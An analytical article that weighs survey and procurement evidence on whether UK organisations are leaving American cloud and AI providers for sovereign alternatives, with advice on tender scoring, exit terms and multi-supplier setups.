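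This leaves very little support for Damore's claim that the plan was prompting businesses to re-evaluate their suppliers. The claim rested on a BT survey that probably also predates the plan. Ministers and IT managers were more likely responding to the same events. UKTN's *Civo*, for example, linked a surge of interest in data sovereignty to the American tariffs of April 2025. The plan may have added to the concern, but the two later polls can't show that, because the first is about fears of AI and the second is about the general public, most of whom have no say in which cloud their employer uses.

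Two Civo surveys of IT leaders, taken a year apart, give mixed evidence on whether concern is still growing. The share who said data sovereignty was a strategic priority rose from 61% to 73%. The share worried about geopolitical risk was 83% in the first survey and 77% in the second, though the wording differed slightly.

### Considering a switch and making one

Civo reports that 66% of IT leaders "would consider" switching providers to regain control, which doesn't mean they want to switch. The title of Civo's press release, *Two-thirds of UK businesses want to switch cloud providers*, overstates this finding, and ITPro's *Two thirds of UK enterprises want to ditch US cloud providers* overstates it further.

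In the same survey, the share of organisations expecting to rely more on American hyperscalers rose from 12% in 2025 to 28% in 2026, which fits badly with talk of an exodus. (ITPro wrote that the 28% already relied more on them, but Civo had asked about the future.) Each year's survey covered about 1,000 people, so a rise of 16 percentage points is far too large to be chance, if Civo asked the question in the same way both times.

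Boost, in *The numbers are in*, blamed vendor lock-in for the 51-point gap between the 66% who would consider moving and the 15% who had moved. Lock-in is surely part of the explanation, since only one in four IT leaders in the survey believed they could leave a major American provider. Hale (2026), in *Most companies don't think they could leave their main cloud provider quickly*, reported similar doubts in November.

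But the subtraction counts everyone who would consider moving as having tried and failed. Some will have asked a British provider for a price and chosen to stay with a provider such as Microsoft. Boost himself wrote that switching to a smaller provider means accepting higher costs and the risk that it can't grow with the customer.

Asanti's 52% has a similar problem. *UK IT leaders shift cloud strategy over data sovereignty concerns* (Alsop, 2025) described these respondents both as "planning to move away" from American providers and as taking steps to reduce their exposure. A hospital that moves one archive to a server in Leeds has reduced its exposure, even if it keeps everything else on Azure. The survey also sampled only 100 people, so chance alone could move a result by about 10 points either way, and could move the 52% by more because it covers only the cloud users among them.

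Asanti found in October 2024 that 91% of organisations were moving at least some applications out of the public cloud. Moving a single application was enough to count, and the survey came before Donald Trump's second term. The reasons were mostly practical, such as cost, limited control and slow data transfers. Kelly, in *A looming hyperscaler exodus*, likewise attributed much of the movement over the previous two years to rising prices. So a British company that takes work back from AWS may simply be trying to save money.

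Small firms are even more sensitive to price. In the IONOS survey, 27% insisted on a trustworthy European vendor for AI, but 25% would use only free tools. Just 12% were willing to pay between £44 and £87 a month, the range IONOS considered the "sweet spot" in other European markets. The most common buying criterion was reliable results, at 56%. To win these customers, a European supplier will have to offer reliable results at a low price.

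### Two-thirds have an exit plan

Red Hat reported that 67% of UK firms had an exit strategy ready in case their main AI provider restricted access, and that 43% of the firms with a strategy expected moderate to significant disruption. The fuller text of the press release makes this clear by applying the 43% to "those organisations" that have a strategy. The summary at the top could be read as giving both figures as shares of all firms, in which case the worried firms might be the ones without a plan.

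In a sample of 100, that means 67 firms had a plan, and about 29 of those expected it to leave them with at least moderate disruption. Only about 38 had a plan and did not expect that much disruption. The 43% comes from just 67 people, so it could be off by 12 points in either direction.

An organisation can have an exit strategy and still expect disruption. A more useful figure would be how many of the 67 had tried sending real work to a second provider, because a document that names an alternative supplier could count as an exit strategy. Agents make these strategies harder to judge. In the UK sample, 87% already used agents but only 25% claimed strong rules for governing them, so some firms may not have a full list of what they would need to replace.

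Red Hat found a similar level of planning across the five countries, at 63%. The interviews took place between 20 and 31 March 2026, more than two months before Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5. Asking the same firms again now would be a much better test, because at least some of them will have found out whether their plan worked.

### The 35% who know where their data is

Verdict wrote that 35% of respondents to Civo's 2025 survey didn't appear to know which legal jurisdiction their data was stored in. The House of Lords Library quoted the opposite finding from Civo's 2026 report, that only 35% of organisations had full clarity about where their data is located and governed.

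Verdict reversed Civo's figure. Civo said in its original 2025 announcement that only 35% had "full insight" into the jurisdiction where their data was hosted. The other 65% lacked it, which is nearly twice the share Verdict reported, though some of them may be unsure only about their backups.

Other surveys had similar results. In the team.blue survey, 67% of firms were unsure exactly where their data was. Red Hat's respondents were more confident, with 48% reporting complete visibility, but the question was about AI.

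Civo reports exactly 35% in both years. The 2026 report compares several other results with the year before but not this one, so Civo may have reused the old figure. If Civo did ask again, organisations knew no more about where their data was than a year earlier, despite the boardroom discussion in between. A firm needs to know this before it can choose a sovereign supplier, and it can probably find out in a few weeks for much less than the cost of moving.

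### What they signed

*UK Business Data Survey 2026* (Zych, 2026) is the best official source on how British businesses store their data. Ipsos interviewed 4,450 businesses for the government between October 2025 and January 2026. Of those that handled digital data, 31% used a public cloud provider such as AWS, Azure or Google Cloud, and 27% had servers on their own premises. Among businesses with at least 250 staff, 60% used a public cloud and 60% had their own servers, so at least a fifth must have used both.

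These figures give a baseline from just before the plan. They don't distinguish American providers from British ones, and they understate reliance on the hyperscalers, because another 22% of businesses stored data through somebody else's software. For many small businesses, the software supplier makes the decision about sovereignty. A plumber who buys accounting software from a British company, for example, may have records on AWS without having chosen it.

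Large public contracts give more detail about individual decisions. HMRC's choice of AWS is the clearest case, and the dates in HMRC's *Procurement for the provision of Hyperscaler Services to enable Data Centre Exit* (2025) show that the plan did not influence it. HMRC gave notice of the purchase in March 2025, invited bids in June 2025 and announced the award in March 2026. It wanted to move its services out of three data centres by June 2028. The short public description lists cost, risk, timescale and continuity of service as considerations, but not sovereignty.

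The Ministry of Defence wanted a sovereign service but chose Google to provide it. The European Commission made a similar compromise when it awarded its own sovereignty contracts to four providers. One of the winning groups includes Google Cloud, according to ITPro. So even buyers who want sovereignty may decide that an American company can supply part of it.

The first two contracts under the government's scheme for British AI companies were together worth about 1% as much as HMRC's contract with AWS. Lloyds and NatWest are helping to shape Cosine's British coding model, but neither appears to have replaced an American model with it. No British organisation seems to have said publicly that it left a hyperscaler because of the plan, though some may have left quietly, since few companies announce a change of cloud provider.

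An organisation may also depend on a supplier less than the value of their contract suggests. Verdict reported in 2025 that only a quarter of England's 215 NHS trusts were using the data platform Palantir had won the contract to build, and that two trusts said they had better alternatives.

Mike Bracken, a former head of the Government Digital Service, pointed out to Verdict that Britain removed the Chinese company Huawei from its telecoms network and kept the network running. But telecoms companies did that because the government told them to, whereas retailers are under no such order to leave Amazon's cloud and will switch only if an alternative's price and service are good enough.

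### Why market shares can't settle it yet

If many customers left the hyperscalers, the hyperscalers' market share would eventually fall. The latest worldwide estimate quoted by the House of Lords Library is too early to show any effect of the plan. It covers the third quarter of 2025, when the eight largest cloud companies, all American or Chinese, together had 75% of the market. Figures for Britain in the second half of 2026 will take time to appear.

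Any move to British providers may barely show in the hyperscalers' revenue by December 2026. Suppose cloud contracts last three years and end evenly over that period. About a sixth of them would have come up for renewal between June and December. If 15% of those customers had moved to a British provider, the hyperscalers would have lost only 2.5% of their British customers, and growth in AI could easily hide the lost revenue. So the lack of a visible change by December is weak evidence that the plan had no effect, since buyers who read about it in June may not have had a decision to make yet.

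The research firm Gartner expects spending on sovereign cloud in Europe to triple between 2025 and 2027, according to ITPro's *Digital rights organizers warn UK is too reliant on big tech*. Even if the forecast is right, it wouldn't necessarily mean customers were leaving American companies. Amazon has opened a European Sovereign Cloud, and Microsoft sells a version of Azure that customers can run disconnected from its own network. If those services count as sovereign, the hyperscalers could take a good part of the growth.

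### Sovereignty in a tender

A manager can sincerely call sovereignty vital and still buy from an American company, because a tender has other criteria. Suppose a housing association gives 60% of the marks for price, 30% for quality and 10% for sovereignty, and receives two bids of equal quality. The American provider bids £400,000 and scores 3 out of 10 for sovereignty, while the British one bids £500,000 and scores 10.

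The cheaper American bid gets all 60 marks for price, and the British bid gets 48, in proportion to its higher cost. Adding the marks for sovereignty gives the American bid 63 and the British bid 58, so the American company wins even though the association took sovereignty into account. To reverse the result, the association would have to give sovereignty at least 16% of the marks and take the extra from price.

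It could instead make a particular protection compulsory, such as allowing only staff in Britain to log in to tenants' records. Any provider that can't meet the condition is then excluded, whatever its price. This is much stronger than awarding a few extra marks, but it also costs more if only one bidder qualifies, so it makes sense only for systems that need the protection.

The first step is therefore to sort the workloads. Asanti recommended matching the hosting to the sensitivity of the work, which is good advice even though Asanti sells one kind of hosting. The housing association could host its public website wherever that is cheapest, and apply the compulsory condition only to rent arrears and medical notes.

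Large organisations already seem to treat sovereign cloud as one option among several. In a 2025 survey of more than 900 IT and business leaders by IDC, a market research firm, 55% used sovereign cloud alongside other types, or expected to. Another 37%, who worked mainly on their own premises, said sovereign cloud was or would be their only type of cloud. IDC also described how a company might split its AI work, training a model in one place, having it search company documents in another and running its agents in a third.

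IDC's *Digital Sovereignty Reconsidered* (2026), which Microsoft sponsored, advises buyers to care less about where data is hosted and more about how they exercise control and prove it. That advice suits Microsoft, but it is still useful as a test because buyers can ask any supplier for the proof.

Promises about location most often fail in **support**. Warren O'Driscoll of NTT Data told Verdict that support and backup arrangements often require providers to move or handle data offshore. A contract can list the countries from which staff may log in, require the customer's approval for each session, and give the customer a record of what staff did. The association should check what happens to faults overnight, when a provider whose British staff work days might normally pass them to engineers in another country. If the association forbids that, it may have to pay for a British night shift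 or wait until morning.

**Exit terms** need a realistic timetable, and HMRC's is a good guide for a large organisation. Its first notice came 39 months before the deadline for leaving its data centres. Choosing a supplier took 12 of those months, which left 27 for the move. A small firm will need far less time, but a contract that lets the supplier leave with 30 days' notice would be dangerous for either. The customer should be able to keep the old service running at the agreed price until the move is finished, and get its data back in a format that other companies' software can read.

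**Adding a second supplier** is easiest when the buyer controls the connection between its own systems and the supplier. The government has that control with Notify, its service for sending texts and other messages to the public. Bracken's team built it after finding hundreds of separate messaging contracts across government. Departments now send messages through one platform, and the phone companies behind it compete on price and features for a share of the traffic. Bracken is describing his own team's work, but public bodies in Canada, Australia and several other countries have also adopted the system, which suggests he isn't exaggerating much.

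A customer database is much harder to move than text messages, so most firms should keep the second supplier for services they can't go a day without. Outages are a reason to do this even for firms that don't care about sovereignty. In Zych's survey, 58% of large businesses that stored data off their premises had been affected by a server or cloud failure in the previous 12 months. A bank could start by routing its fraud alerts through two companies and leave its customer records where they are.
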